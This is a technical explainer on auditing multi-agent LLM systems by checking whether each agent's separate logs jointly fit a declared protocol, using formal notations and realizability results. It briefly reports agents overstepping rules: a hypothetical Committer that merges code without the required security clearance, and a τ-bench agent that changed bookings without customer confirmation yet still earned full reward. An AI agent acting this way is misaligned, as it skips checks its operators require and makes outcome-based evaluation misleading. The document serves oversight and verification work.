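# Checking whether the separate logs of several AI agents fit a declared interaction protocol

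## What the check decides, with an example

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next action, such as calling a tool, changing a file or messaging another program. Developers often split a job among several agents that coordinate by sending each other messages, and they may declare a protocol that specifies which messages the agents can exchange and in what order. After the job, an auditor may want to know whether the agents followed the protocol. Often the only evidence is one log per agent, and the auditor has to work out whether those logs could together have come from a run the protocol allows. This problem belongs to runtime verification, the branch of computer science that compares records of what a system did with a specification of what it should do. Most of the methods predate language models. Some come from the study of distributed systems, and others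 from multiparty session types, a notation for describing a whole conversation among programs, from which each program's part can be derived.

Checking would be easier with a single log of everything, but agents from different companies rarely produce one. An early version (0.2.1) of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an open standard for messages between agents, aims to let them cooperate "without needing access to each other's internal state". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, recommends a shared, tamper-evident log. It also asks each participant to sign a record of the actions its own agents took in its own systems, but cautions that a signature commits the participant to the record without proving that the action happened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*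 (2026) assigns the job of reconciling the separate records to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that starts the agents and routes work between them.

### Events, logs and sessions

An *event* is one agent's logged send or receive of a message. For a message m, !m is the send and ?m is the receive. A delivered message normally produces both events, one in the sender's log and one in the receiver's. An agent's *local log* lists its events in the order the agent recorded them.

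An agent may take part in several runs of the same protocol at once, and its raw records will mix them. Every message in a run carries the same *session identifier*, which lets the auditor separate the runs. A *multitrace* is the set of local logs from one run, one per agent, with no order given between events in different logs.

In *Runtime Verification of Interactions Using Automata*, Weil-Kennedy, Rammal and colleagues (2025) check multitraces assuming that each location orders its own events correctly, no events are missing, and messages carry session marks. They also consider only a message's type, not its data. For language-model agents, the assumption that no events are missing is probably the least likely to hold, since *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes missing or detached logs as a structural feature of realistic deployments.

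### A protocol for merging code

Four agents handle a change to a codebase. Planner directs the work, Tester runs the tests, Security scans the change for vulnerabilities, and Committer merges it. Version 1 of their protocol allows two kinds of run:

```
Version 1

  test      Planner   → Tester
  Planner then chooses scan or skip.

  If scan:                           If skip:
  scan      Planner   → Security     skip      Planner   → Security
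  pass      Tester    → Committer    pass      Tester    → Committer
  clear     Security  → Committer    merged    Committer → Planner
  merged    Committer → Planner
```

Each agent performs its own events in the order listed. After scan, for instance, Committer receives pass, then clear, and then sends merged. Between agents, version 1 requires only that each message be sent before it is received, so Tester can still be running tests while Planner asks Security for a scan. The run is complete when Planner receives merged.

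Agent developers write protocols with this kind of fork. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) uses a workflow in which a Planner decides whether a human Reviewer should critique a plan. The plan goes to an Executor either way, and an Orchestrator waits for the critique only if the Planner asked for the review.

The part of the protocol that one agent can see and must follow is that agent's *projection*. Version 1 has no loops, so its projections amount to a short list of permitted logs:

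| Agent | Permitted log after scan | Permitted log after skip |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | !test !scan ?merged | !test !skip ?merged |
| Tester | ?test !pass | ?test !pass |
| Security | ?scan !clear | ?skip |
| Committer | ?pass ?clear !merged | ?pass !merged |

Tester's log is the same in both branches. Committer can tell the branches apart only by whether the message `clear` arrives, because no agent in version 1 sends it a message stating Planner's choice.

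### Putting the logs back together

Suppose the four agents hand over exactly the logs in the scan column. The auditor has ten events and wants to know what happened overall. An *interleaving* is a single sequence that merges all the local logs and keeps the order within each. One interleaving of these logs is

!test ?test !scan ?scan !pass !clear ?pass ?clear !merged ?merged

and there are 25,199 others. Most of them are absurd, because in most of them some agent receives a message before anyone has sent it.

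*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defines the relation that rules these out, *happened-before*. It is the smallest relation that meets three conditions. An event happened before every event that comes later in the same agent's order. The send of a message happened before its receipt. If a happened before b and b happened before c, then a happened before c. Two events are concurrent when neither happened before the other. In the scan run, !test happened before !merged by way of ?test, !pass and ?pass, though Planner and Committer exchange nothing directly until the end. Tester's !pass and Security's !clear are concurrent.

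Only 20 of the 25,200 interleavings respect happened-before. Marzullo and Neiger (1991) call such an order a linearization in *Detection of Global State Predicates*. The logs alone are not enough to choose among these 20. Timestamps might help, but the parts of a distributed system may not share a clock, which would make it hard to sort their events into one sequence (Mahe, Bannour and colleagues, 2024, *Efficient Interaction-Based Offline Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems with Lifeline Removal*).

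### Joint conformance

The check therefore requires less than reconstructing the actual run. A multitrace has *joint conformance* when at least one interleaving of its local logs is a run the global protocol allows. It is *locally correct* when each local log, taken alone, matches the protocol's projection onto that agent.

The two properties are easier to compare in symbols. Let L be the set of complete runs the protocol allows, let μᵢ be the log of agent i, and for a run w let w|ᵢ be what remains after deleting every event that belongs to some other agent. Then

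- locally correct: for every i there is a run w in L with w|ᵢ = μᵢ;
- joint conformance: there is a run w in L such that, for every i, w|ᵢ = μᵢ.

A run that reduces to μᵢ for every agent is an interleaving of the logs, so the second line restates the definition. The lines differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". For local correctness, each log can match a different run, but for joint conformance, a single run must match all of them. Joint conformance therefore implies local correctness, but logs can be locally correct without jointly conforming.

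The scan-column logs pass because the interleaving written out above is a run of version 1, as are all twenty linearizations. In general, though, a pass shows only that at least one order consistent with the logs is allowed, not that the agents followed an allowed order. For example, a stricter protocol might let Security send clear only after Tester has sent pass. Sixteen of the twenty linearizations satisfy that rule and four break it. The logs would still pass, even though the actual run might have been one of the four. *A small-step approach to multi-trace checking against interactions* (Mahe, Bannour and colleagues, 2020) defines the verdict in the same way, as Pass if some accepted order reduces to the observed logs and Fail if none does.

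Cooper and Marzullo (1991), in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates*, drew a related distinction for debugging. A condition on the system's state *possibly* held if it was true at some point in at least one execution consistent with the observations, and *definitely* held if it was true at some point in every such execution. They treated a possible error as grounds for suspicion, because the program almost certainly has a bug even if this particular run never entered the erroneous state. Joint conformance instead uses possibility to clear a run, which passes if at least one order consistent with the logs follows the protocol. This makes the check fairly lenient, so a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. A failure means that every interleaving breaks the protocol, provided the logs are complete and accurate.

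### The suspect run

Now take a different session of version 1, with these logs:

| Agent | Log in the suspect run | Branch the log fits |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | !test !scan ?merged | scan |
| Tester | ?test !pass | either |
| Security | ?scan !clear | scan |
| Committer | ?pass !merged | skip |

Every row appears in the table of permitted logs, so the multitrace is locally correct. An auditor who compared each agent's log with that agent's projection would find nothing wrong. Planner asked for a scan and was later told that the change had been merged. Security scanned the change and cleared it. Committer received a pass and merged, as it should when Planner skips the scan.

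The suspect logs do not fit together. They contain nine events in total, but a complete run of version 1 has ten with scan and eight with skip. So none of the logs' 7,560 interleavings, including the 55 that respect happened-before, is a run of version 1.

Committer followed the skip branch while Planner and Security followed the scan branch, so Committer merged code without the clearance that Planner's choice required. In a proper scan run, Security's !clear comes before Committer's !merged in the happened-before order, because Committer must receive clear before it can continue. In the suspect run, the two events are concurrent. The run would still be wrong even if a perfect clock showed that Security sent clear a minute before the merge, because Committer merged without having received it.

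No single log shows any of this. Two together do: Security's log contains !clear, and Committer's contains a merge with no ?clear before it. (If Committer did receive clear and its logger dropped the event, the true run was fine and the records are at fault, which is why the verdict depends on complete logs.)

Weil-Kennedy and colleagues give a similar example from networking. A client publishes messages on a topic that a broker hosts, and a second client may or may not subscribe. In their faulty multitrace, the second client's log shows that it sent a subscription, while the broker's log fits only the branch without one. Each log is locally correct, but no interleaving of the logs is acceptable. The first client's log fits both branches, as Tester's does. For their experiments, Weil-Kennedy and colleagues produced many multitraces with this kind of fault by mixing local logs from different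 correct runs. The suspect run is such a mixture, with Committer's log from a skip run and the other three from a scan run.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Did the agents behave?" can mean at least three things.

Fitting the protocol can mean that each agent followed its own part, called its projection. Local correctness checks this one log at a time. A failure identifies the agent whose log departs from its projection, which is useful to whoever maintains the system, and Weil-Kennedy and colleagues report such errors separately for that reason.

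It can also mean joint conformance, which is whether the logs fit together. A failure of joint conformance may not show who is at fault. In the suspect run, one could blame Committer for merging too early, or just as easily blame whoever designed version 1, which leaves Committer to guess whether a clearance is coming.

It can also refer to the quality of the work, which neither property measures. Tester could send pass without running any tests, and the event would still be !pass. In their own system, Bollig and colleagues treat each call to a language model as an opaque step with typed inputs and outputs, and they prove properties of the message-passing around it, such as freedom from deadlock. Their guarantee explicitly excludes the correctness of the model's output and the success of the task.

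Good results can also come from a broken procedure. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, tested a customer-service agent on airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking, and Sikaroudi instructed the simulated customers to push back the first time the agent asked for one. In the first such run with Claude Haiku 5.5, an agent with no enforcement of the rule made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks. Eight of the 13 still earned full reward because the database ended in the expected state. The experiment involved one agent and a customer, so it doesn't test joint conformance, but it shows that a good outcome is weak evidence that the procedure was followed. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such cases "corrupt success" and scores agents on procedural integrity separately from utility,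 efficiency and interaction quality. In its evaluation of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral, integrity was orthogonal to the other three measures.

The suspect run may well be a case of this. Security sent clear, so the merged code was perhaps safe. An auditor who only inspected the code would have no reason to object, but the next time Committer merges early, Security may be about to report a vulnerability.

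### The order of the work

The auditor first states the protocol precisely enough to determine which runs it allows, and derives each agent's projection from it. Next, the auditor turns the agents' raw records into send and receive events, sorts the events by session, and recovers as much of happened-before as the records support. The auditor then decides whether the logs fit the protocol by searching for an allowed interleaving. Interpreting the result comes last, because what the auditor can conclude about the agents from a pass or a failure depends on how well each earlier step went.

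## Writing the protocol in a form that can be checked

The listing of version 1 is a *global protocol*, which describes from an outside viewpoint every exchange the agents may carry out together. Its arrows don't specify whether Tester may send pass before Planner has sent scan, so the surrounding English had to. A checking program needs a notation that specifies the order unambiguously. Researchers have developed several such notations, and they differ enough that the same logs can fit a protocol written in one and violate what looks like the same protocol in another.

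### Global types

Honda, Yoshida and Carbone (2008), in *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types*, extended a theory of two-party conversations to any number of parties. They write the global protocol as a *global type*. The core grammar, in the notation of later papers, is short:

G ::= p → q : { m₁ . G₁ , … , mₙ . Gₙ } | μX.G | X | end

In the first form, agent p picks one of the labels m₁ to mₙ and sends that message to q, and the session continues as the G that follows the label. With only one label there is no choice, and the braces disappear. μX.G marks a place called X, and a later X jumps back to it, which produces a loop. The session stops at end. Version 1 becomes:

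```
Planner → Tester : test .
Planner → Security : {
    scan . Tester → Committer : pass .
           Security → Committer : clear .
           Committer → Planner : merged . end ,
    skip . Tester → Committer : pass .
           Committer → Planner : merged . end
}
```

The dot imposes a weaker order than "and then". *Monitoring Networks through Multiparty Session Types* (Bocchi, Chen and colleagues) explains it with pairs of messages. If r1 sends to r2 and the next line has r3 sending to r4, the two messages are unordered, since r3 cannot tell when the first one arrived. If r2 is the next sender, it must first receive r1's message. If r1 sends both, it must send them in the written order, but the first may still be in transit when the second goes out. On this reading, Tester may send pass before Planner sends scan, as version 1 intends.

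Agents may be unable to carry out a protocol even if its syntax is valid. The usual rules for deriving projections reject version 1 because Committer cannot tell which branch it is in.

Scribble is a practical language based on global types. Its syntax resembles Java, with lines such as `test() from Planner to Tester;` and blocks that begin `choice at Planner`. A deployer may not need to write the protocol separately, because Sikaroudi's Concordat derives it from annotations on an ordinary agent class.

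Plain global types specify little about data. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2019), in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, point out that Scribble's state machines track message names and data types but not values, so a seller can answer a request for a fig with an offer of jam. Bocchi and colleagues add conditions on values. In their cash-machine protocol, a withdrawal must be positive and no larger than the balance the server has just sent. A similar condition could require Committer to merge the version of the code that Tester tested.

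The original theory also fixes the participants at the start, which is awkward for a Planner that recruits helpers as it goes. *Dynamic Multirole Session Types* (2011) adds roles that any number of agents can join or leave. In *Correct implementation of agent interaction protocols* (2025), Bergenti, Egidi and colleagues object that this needs a central register of who holds which role. They instead group agents into "role sets" that members can quit. Each set has one coordinator that talks to every member.

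Support for concurrency depends on the version. *CoMPSeT* (2025), a framework for comparing these theories, includes parallel composition in its grammar, but Chopra and colleagues found no parallel operator in the main Scribble language. Bocchi and colleagues allow parallel composition only when each role appears on just one side of it.

### Charts and interaction languages

A *message sequence chart* has one vertical line per agent and one arrow per message. A single chart shows one pattern of communication, so a protocol with choices or loops needs a way to combine charts. Mahe and colleagues use an interaction language for this, in which a protocol is a term built from single events with a few operators:

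- strict(A, B): everything in A happens before anything in B.
- seq(A, B), or weak sequencing: each agent finishes its own part of A before starting its own part of B.
- par(A, B): the events of A and B mix freely.
- alt(A, B): one or the other happens.

A delivered message is strict(Tester!pass, Committer?pass), abbreviated here to Tester→Committer: pass. Version 1 is then

```
seq( Planner→Tester: test,
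     alt( seq( Planner→Security: scan,
               Tester→Committer: pass,
               Security→Committer: clear,
               Committer→Planner: merged ),
          seq( Planner→Security: skip,
               Tester→Committer: pass,
               Committer→Planner: merged ) ) )
```

where a seq with more than two parts stands for nested ones.

The messages pass and clear show how the operators differ. Both go to Committer, from different senders.

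| Combination | Orders it allows |
|---|---|
| strict(pass, clear) | !pass ?pass !clear ?clear |
| seq(pass, clear) | the order above, !pass !clear ?pass ?clear, and !clear !pass ?pass ?clear |
| par(pass, clear) | all six orders in which each send precedes its receive |

Replacing every seq in version 1 with strict would cut the twenty possible orders of the scan run to one, but this makes no difference to an auditor who has only complete separate logs. Under either operator, Tester's log is !pass, Security's is !clear and Committer's is ?pass ?clear. Both strict and seq put each agent's part of A before its part of B, so they permit the same sets of local logs. The choice matters once the auditor has evidence about order across agents, such as reliable timestamps. Replacing seq with par does change the permitted logs, because Committer may then record ?clear before ?pass.

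The language has three loops: the strict loop repeats its body using strict, the weak loop using seq, and the parallel loop using par. Suppose the body is a test request from Planner followed by a result from Tester. With the strict and weak loops, Planner's log must alternate between !test and ?result. The parallel loop also accepts !test !test ?result ?result, where Planner sends a second request before the first result arrives. Chopra and colleagues found that a recursive Scribble protocol for repeated price requests excluded this kind of overlap.

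Mahe and colleagues' language has a finite set of agents and no conditions on data. Its main attraction for an auditor is the tools. Mahe and colleagues' checker takes multitraces directly. Weil-Kennedy and colleagues' checker does too, but it first turns the interaction into automata that it can reuse for many multitraces.

### Information protocols

Munindar Singh's BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, doesn't specify an order of messages at all. A BSPL protocol lists the information that each message carries and what its sender must know beforehand. Here is a small one for the security scan:

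```
Scan {
  roles Planner, Security
  parameters out ID key, out change, out finding

  Planner  → Security: scan[out ID key, out change]
  Planner  → Security: deadline[in ID key, out due]
  Security → Planner: clear[in ID key, in change, out finding]
  Security → Planner: block[in ID key, in change, out finding]
}
```

A sender must already know every parameter marked `in`. It must not yet know a parameter marked `out`, whose value it creates by sending the message. A parameter marked `nil` is one that the sender must not know and does not create. *Langshaw* (2026), which presents a newer protocol language, gives the rule formally. If Kₓ(p) means "agent x knows the value of p", then x may send a message if Kₓ(p) is true for every `in` parameter and false for every `out` and `nil` parameter. Receiving a message has no such precondition and adds the message's values to what the receiver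 knows.

These marks determine the order of messages where order matters. Security cannot send clear until it has received scan, because only scan carries the change. It cannot send both clear and block, because each creates the finding. If the network delivers deadline before scan, Security knows the ID and the due date but not the change, so it has to wait.

BSPL's rules apply only to sending, so messages can arrive in any order without breaking them. Resending a message is also harmless, because a duplicate adds nothing to what the receiver knows. *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) runs BSPL agents over UDP, an internet protocol that may drop or reorder messages.

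The `key` serves as a session identifier. Each parameter can have only one value for a given ID, so a `clear` message violates the protocol if it names a different change from the `scan` message with the same ID. Any number of scans can overlap, each with its own ID. Chopra and colleagues argue that this is safer than tagging messages with a conversation identifier outside the protocol, because developers would have to check for themselves that no identifier had been reused.

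A checker can catch such mismatches only if the logs contain parameter values as well as message names. Values never change, so revising a request needs a second key for the version number. Chopra and colleagues report that another team tried to write protocols in BSPL and judged it "more of a core calculus than a usable notation".

Their own comparison gives BSPL full marks on all seven criteria, ahead of Scribble and three other languages. Singh designed BSPL, so the worked examples are more useful than the scores. They also cite an evaluation by researchers who work on trace expressions that rated trace expressions above BSPL for support for self-adapting agents and for editing tools.

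### Trace expressions

Trace expressions come from research on multi-agent systems, and they grew out of global types. In 2012 Ancona, Drossopoulou and Mascardi, in *Automatic Generation of Self-Monitoring MASs from Multiparty Global Session Types in Jason*, used a global type as the state of a monitor. Each message must match a step that the current type allows, and the monitor then keeps whatever remains of the type. In a later version that Chopra and colleagues describe, ; stands for sequence, ∨ for choice and | for free mixing, or shuffle. If each message name stands for the moment of sending, version 1 is

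test ; ( ((pass | (scan ; clear)) ; merged) ∨ ((pass ; merged) | skip) )

After test and then pass, the monitor is left with the expression (scan ; clear ; merged) ∨ (merged | skip). If scan comes next, only clear ; merged remains. A message that fits no remaining branch is a violation, and the run may stop only when the remaining expression allows an empty sequence. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) reports experiments showing that checking time is in most cases proportional to the length of the trace.

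Ancona and colleagues' monitor can also check the type of a message's content. A later variant with parameters links values across messages, but Chopra and colleagues show that it still allows two requests with the same ID to name different items. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) continues this line of work.

The drawback of a trace expression is that it reads a single sequence, so someone has to merge the separate logs first. *RV4JaCa* (2022), which adds runtime checking to a platform for programming agents, describes earlier work that splits a global trace expression into a partial one for each agent.

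### Delivery is part of the protocol

A global protocol contains no network, so the notation or the deployer has to supply one.

| Notation | Delivery it assumes | What checks behaviour against it |
|---|---|---|
| Global types, Scribble | one first-in-first-out queue for each sender and receiver | a live monitor for each agent (Bocchi and colleagues) |
| Interaction languages | no fixed queue; the operators decide which orders of receipt are allowed | multitrace checkers (Mahe and colleagues; Weil-Kennedy and colleagues) |
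| BSPL | none; messages may be lost or reordered | a component in each agent that vets its sends (Christie and colleagues) |
| Trace expressions | queues or unordered delivery, depending on the version | a central live monitor (Ancona and colleagues) |

Bollig and colleagues, whose chart language is meant for language-model agents, also assume one queue for each ordered pair of agents.

Two messages are enough to change a verdict. Suppose Planner sends Security scan and then deadline, and the logs are:

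| Agent | Log |
|---|---|
| Planner | !scan !deadline |
| Security | ?deadline ?scan |

These logs fail if Planner's messages to Security go through a first-in-first-out queue, because no run could produce them. If delivery is unordered, the first message just took longer to arrive, and the logs pass against the BSPL protocol above. Chopra and colleagues use an equivalent example, in which a buyer sends Want and then WillPay.

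Even with unordered delivery, the verdict depends on which events "then" puts in order. Chopra and colleagues describe four readings, taken from *On the Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols* (2019), in which either the sending or the receipt of the first message must come before either the sending or the receipt of the second. The logs pass if scan only has to be sent before deadline is sent. They fail if scan has to be received before deadline is received, though no agent could have guaranteed that order on an unordered network.

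Some systems give each agent a single mailbox, a queue for messages from everyone. *A Partial Order View of Message-Passing Communication Models* (Di Giusto, Ferré and colleagues, 2022) defines this model by the rule that an agent receives its messages in the order they were sent, whoever sent them. In version 1, Committer receives pass from Tester and then clear from Security. If timestamps show that Security sent clear before Tester sent pass, the logs fit the protocol when Committer has a separate queue for each sender, but not when it has a single mailbox.

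The delivery model can also cause problems for the agents themselves. *On the Impact of the Communication Model on Realisability* (Di Giusto, Lozes and Urso, 2025) shows that a protocol of this shape, with two senders and one receiver, works with separate queues but can deadlock with a mailbox, because the message that arrives early sits at the head of the queue while the receiver waits for the other one. *Implementability of Global Distributed Protocols modulo Network Architectures* (Li and Wies, 2026) presents a checker, Sprout(A), that takes the delivery model as an input. One of the paper's task-scheduling protocols works with separate queues and fails with mailboxes, but works if each mailbox is unordered.

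Queues also affect how an auditor should treat lost messages. Under Di Giusto, Ferré and colleagues' definition of separate queues, a message that never arrives blocks every later one from the same sender to the same receiver. If Security's log contained only ?deadline, the logs would be impossible with a queue but possible on an unordered network, where the scan message might still be in transit.

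### Where false alarms come from

A protocol can reject a run in which nothing went wrong if it requires messages to arrive in an unnecessary order. Version 1 makes Committer receive pass before clear, although safety only requires it to have both before merging. If Security finishes first and Committer's logger records messages as they arrive, the log will be ?clear ?pass !merged, which fails the check. In an interaction language, the designer can fix this by putting the two messages inside par. The parallel operator of Bocchi and colleagues doesn't allow this, because Committer would appear on both sides.

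Scribble avoids the problem by making the agent wait on one queue at a time, so Committer would take pass first even if clear had already arrived. The log then has to record when the agent took each message rather than when the message arrived. Chopra and colleagues object that waiting this way stops an agent from acting on a message as soon as it arrives.

They also give a case where the notation can lead a designer to impose too strict an order. After a buyer's request, the buyer may pay and the seller may ship, and the two messages may cross. Scribble and both versions of trace expressions in their comparison reject this protocol, because the parties would have to agree on who goes first without communicating. A designer who avoids the rejection by requiring payment first will see alarms whenever a seller ships before the payment arrives.

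Requiring an unnecessary order between different agents matters less when checking separate logs than when monitoring live. If the scan branch is written as the fixed sequence test ; scan ; pass ; clear ; merged, it allows only one order of sending. A central monitor would then reject eight of the twenty valid orders. Separate logs from any of those eight would still pass, because the auditor needs only one acceptable interleaving.

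A protocol also causes false alarms when it leaves out the ways work can fail. Version 1 has no message for a failed test, so the first real bug would produce a violation. Adding a loop of test and fail messages at the start wouldn't fully fix this, because Planner sends scan without waiting for the test result. A fail message could still arrive after scan, where the repaired protocol doesn't allow one.

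Bergenti and colleagues formalise a fuller example, a standard brokering protocol in which a broker finds other agents to carry out a request. Much of their listing deals with refusals, errors and agents that quit. When the broker refuses the request, it also sends stop to the other agents, which would otherwise have no signal to stop waiting. Cancelling a job similarly requires a message to every agent that might still be working.

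A protocol has to define when a retry counts as the same message. If Planner gets no reply and resends the test message, the resend violates version 1, but a BSPL protocol allows an exact copy. A language model may word its request differently when it retries, though, and this violates the BSPL protocol because it puts a new value under an old key.

A timeout is harder to spot because it may leave no message. Ancona and colleagues' monitor warns the developer when a conversation stalls, after four seconds in their example, but the protocol still has to specify what each agent may do next. That choice can weaken the check, because if the designer lets Committer stop waiting for clear and merge anyway, the protocol allows the suspect run.

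## When checking each agent separately is enough

Comparing one agent's log with that agent's projection is quick, and the agent's owner can do it without showing the log to anyone else. These checks can miss a violation, as the suspect run shows. Whether this can happen depends on the protocol, so a designer can find out before any agent runs, and can often change the protocol so that separate checks are enough.

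### Deriving each agent's part

Projection onto an agent keeps only that agent's sends and receives in each branch of the global protocol. It then merges the branches that the agent cannot tell apart.

In version 1, Planner makes the choice itself by sending scan or skip, and Security learns it from whichever message arrives. Tester does the same thing in both branches, so merging them changes nothing. Papers on session types write the results as *local types*. Li, Hou and Yoshida (2026), in *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models*, use ⊕ for a choice that the agent makes by sending and & for a choice that it learns by receiving:

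```
Planner    Tester!test . ⊕{ Security!scan . Committer?merged . end ,
                            Security!skip . Committer?merged . end }
Tester     Planner?test . Committer!pass . end
Security   &{ Planner?scan . Committer!clear . end ,
              Planner?skip . end }
```

Committer is left with two sequences to merge:

```
after scan   Tester?pass . Security?clear . Planner!merged . end
after skip   Tester?pass . Planner!merged . end
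```

Both sequences begin with ?pass, so Committer can take that step without knowing the branch. Next it has to wait for clear if Planner chose scan, or send merged if Planner chose skip. The merge fails because Committer can't determine Planner's choice from the messages it has received. A list of permitted logs can include both sequences, but Committer couldn't use that list to decide what to do next.

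*Top-Down or Bottom-Up?* (2024) compares two merge rules. *Plain merging* requires every branch to leave the agent with the same part, as version 1 does for Tester. *Full merging* also accepts branches where the agent first receives different messages from the same sender, and combines those receipts into one larger choice. Neither rule can combine waiting for a message with sending one.

### Telling Committer about the choice

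The repair is to tell Committer what Planner chose. In version 2, Planner does so right after it sends scan or skip:

```
Version 2

  test      Planner   → Tester
  Planner then chooses scan or skip.

  If scan:                                  If skip:
  scan             Planner   → Security     skip          Planner   → Security
  needs-clearance  Planner   → Committer    no-clearance  Planner   → Committer
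  pass             Tester    → Committer    pass          Tester    → Committer
  clear            Security  → Committer    merged        Committer → Planner
  merged           Committer → Planner
```

Committer's two parts now start with different messages from Planner. Plain merging still rejects the protocol, because the parts are not identical, but full merging turns them into a single choice between receiving needs-clearance and receiving no-clearance. The permitted logs become:

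| Agent | Permitted log after scan | Permitted log after skip |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | !test !scan !needs-clearance ?merged | !test !skip !no-clearance ?merged |
| Tester | ?test !pass | ?test !pass |
| Security | ?scan !clear | ?skip |
| Committer | ?needs-clearance ?pass ?clear !merged | ?no-clearance ?pass !merged |

Suppose Committer repeats what it did in the suspect run and merges without waiting for Security. Its log now reads ?needs-clearance ?pass !merged, which appears in neither column. The error was joint before but is now local, so an auditor can find it from Committer's log alone. Fault is also easier to assign, because the log shows that Committer had received Planner's instruction.

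Committer's log could instead read ?no-clearance ?pass !merged, perhaps because its logger recorded the wrong label. That log is locally correct, but Planner's log contains a !needs-clearance with no matching receipt, and Committer's contains a ?no-clearance with no matching send. So the separate checks need to be combined with one joint check that compares sends with receipts.

Version 2 relies on Committer having a separate queue for each sender. With a single first-in-first-out mailbox, Tester's pass could arrive before Planner's needs-clearance and block it.

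### Implied runs

Local checks plus matching messages are still not enough for every protocol, because implementing a set of allowed runs can make other runs unavoidable. *Inference of Message Sequence Charts*, by Alur, Etessami and Yannakakis, shows this. An *implied run* is one that the protocol forbids even though each agent's part of it appears in some allowed run. It is complete, meaning that every message sent is also received.

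Their example is a nuclear plant that must keep its daily amounts of uranium and nitric acid equal. One client adds a unit to each amount, and another doubles each amount. The specification allows two runs, one in which the first client finishes before the second starts and one in which the order is reversed. If both amounts start at one, they both end at four in the first run and at three in the second. But the messages can cross, so the uranium store may add before it doubles while the acid store doubles before it adds, which leaves four units of uranium and three of acid. Each client has still sent exactly what it sends in both allowed runs, and each store's log fits one of those runs.

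This leads to the central result for an auditor. Suppose that three things are true:

1. Each log is locally correct.
2. The messages all match, meaning that at least one interleaving of the logs puts every receipt after its send and leaves no send without a receipt.
3. The protocol allows every run implied by its local parts.

Then the logs jointly conform. The proof uses L, μᵢ and w|ᵢ as in the definition of joint conformance. Condition 2 gives an interleaving w in which all the messages match. Condition 1 gives, for each agent i, an allowed run vᵢ in L with vᵢ|ᵢ = μᵢ = w|ᵢ. So every agent's part of w appears in some allowed run, and w is in L by condition 3. Since w|ᵢ = μᵢ for every i, the logs jointly conform.

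Alur and colleagues call condition 3 a closure condition and prove that it holds exactly when some set of separate programs, one per agent, produces the allowed runs and no other complete runs. The auditor needs this condition because if the protocol forbids even one implied run, the logs of that run are locally correct and fully matched but don't conform.

Condition 2 requires more than equal counts of sends and receipts. If agent A's log is ?x !y and agent B's is ?y !x, each message has one send and one receipt, but each agent would have had to wait for the other to go first. The order of receipts must also fit the delivery model. Condition 2 assumes that the protocol requires every message to be received. Weil-Kennedy and colleagues allow unreceived messages in their interactions, so in their protocols a send without a receipt is not always a fault.

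When the three conditions hold, checking each agent separately can be much faster than checking the whole run. In *Realizability and Verification of MSC Graphs*, Alur, Etessami and Yannakakis (2002) study protocols that combine charts in a graph with choices and loops. Checking every agent's part of a run takes time proportional to the size of the graph times the length of the run. Checking whether the whole run belongs to the protocol is NP-complete when the number of agents can grow, so no known method is fast in every case.

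### Two deployers

A company runs two planner-deployer pairs that never exchange messages with each other. Both pairs must deploy v1 of a service, or both must deploy v2. As a global type:

```
PlannerA → DeployerA : {
    v1 . PlannerB → DeployerB : v1 . end ,
    v2 . PlannerB → DeployerB : v2 . end
}
```

One session produces these logs:

| Agent | Log | Allowed run the log fits |
|---|---|---|
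| PlannerA | !v1 | both v1 |
| DeployerA | ?v1 | both v1 |
| PlannerB | !v2 | both v2 |
| DeployerB | ?v2 | both v2 |

Every log is locally correct, and both messages arrived. The logs can be interleaved in six ways that put each send before its receipt, and the protocol allows none of them. In the suspect run, an auditor could notice a clearance that nobody received, but this run has no such sign of a problem. It is an implied run, so condition 3 fails. Alur and colleagues give a four-process example with the same structure.

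As with the suspect run, perfect clocks wouldn't help. An auditor has to check the two pairs' logs together against the global protocol. Alternatively, the designer could have PlannerA tell PlannerB which version it chose. If PlannerB then deployed the other version, either its own log would be incorrect or its record of PlannerA's message wouldn't match PlannerA's own record.

Two language-model planners might agree without that message because both read the same release ticket. Their logs would usually conform, but only because of the ticket, which is not part of the protocol. If somebody edits the ticket after only one planner has read it, the planners may disagree, and the separate checks will still pass.

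### Getting stuck is a separate problem

Version 1 meets condition 3 even though it gave Committer no usable projection. Suppose each log is locally correct and all the messages match. If Planner sent scan, Security received it and sent clear. Committer must have received clear, so it was on the scan branch too. If Planner sent skip, Security never sent clear, so Committer can't have received it. Either way, all four agents followed the same branch. An auditor who checked each log and also looked for unmatched messages would have caught the suspect run, because none of its logs contains ?clear.

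The agents cannot follow version 1 safely. A Committer that always waits for clear will wait forever after skip. One that merges straight after pass will sometimes leave Security's clearance unread, and the agents then cannot complete an allowed run. Alur and colleagues therefore distinguish *weak realizability*, which is condition 3, from *safe realizability*, which also requires that the agents never deadlock, meaning that they can complete an allowed run from any point they can reach. A safely realizable protocol is implementable in the sense used here. Version 1 is not safely realizable, but version 2 is if each pair of agents has its own queue.

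In another of their examples, which is easy to imagine with language models, two processes must agree on a value, a or b, and each sends the other its preference. The specification contains one run in which both send a and one in which both send b. It meets condition 3, because no permitted log has an agent sending a and then receiving b. But if one sends a at the same moment as the other sends b, neither has a permitted next step.

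Whoever deploys the agents needs a protocol that is free from deadlock, but an auditor judging finished logs does not. If a run got stuck, some log will stop too early or some message will have no receipt, so the logs will correctly fail the check. A protocol can therefore be safe to audit one agent at a time even if the risk of deadlock makes it unfit to run.

### Deciding whether a protocol is implementable

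An implementable protocol always meets condition 3, since any programs that carry it out would also produce its implied runs. A proof that the protocol is implementable therefore justifies checking each agent separately. Separate checks may still be justified if the protocol fails an implementability test, as version 1 shows.

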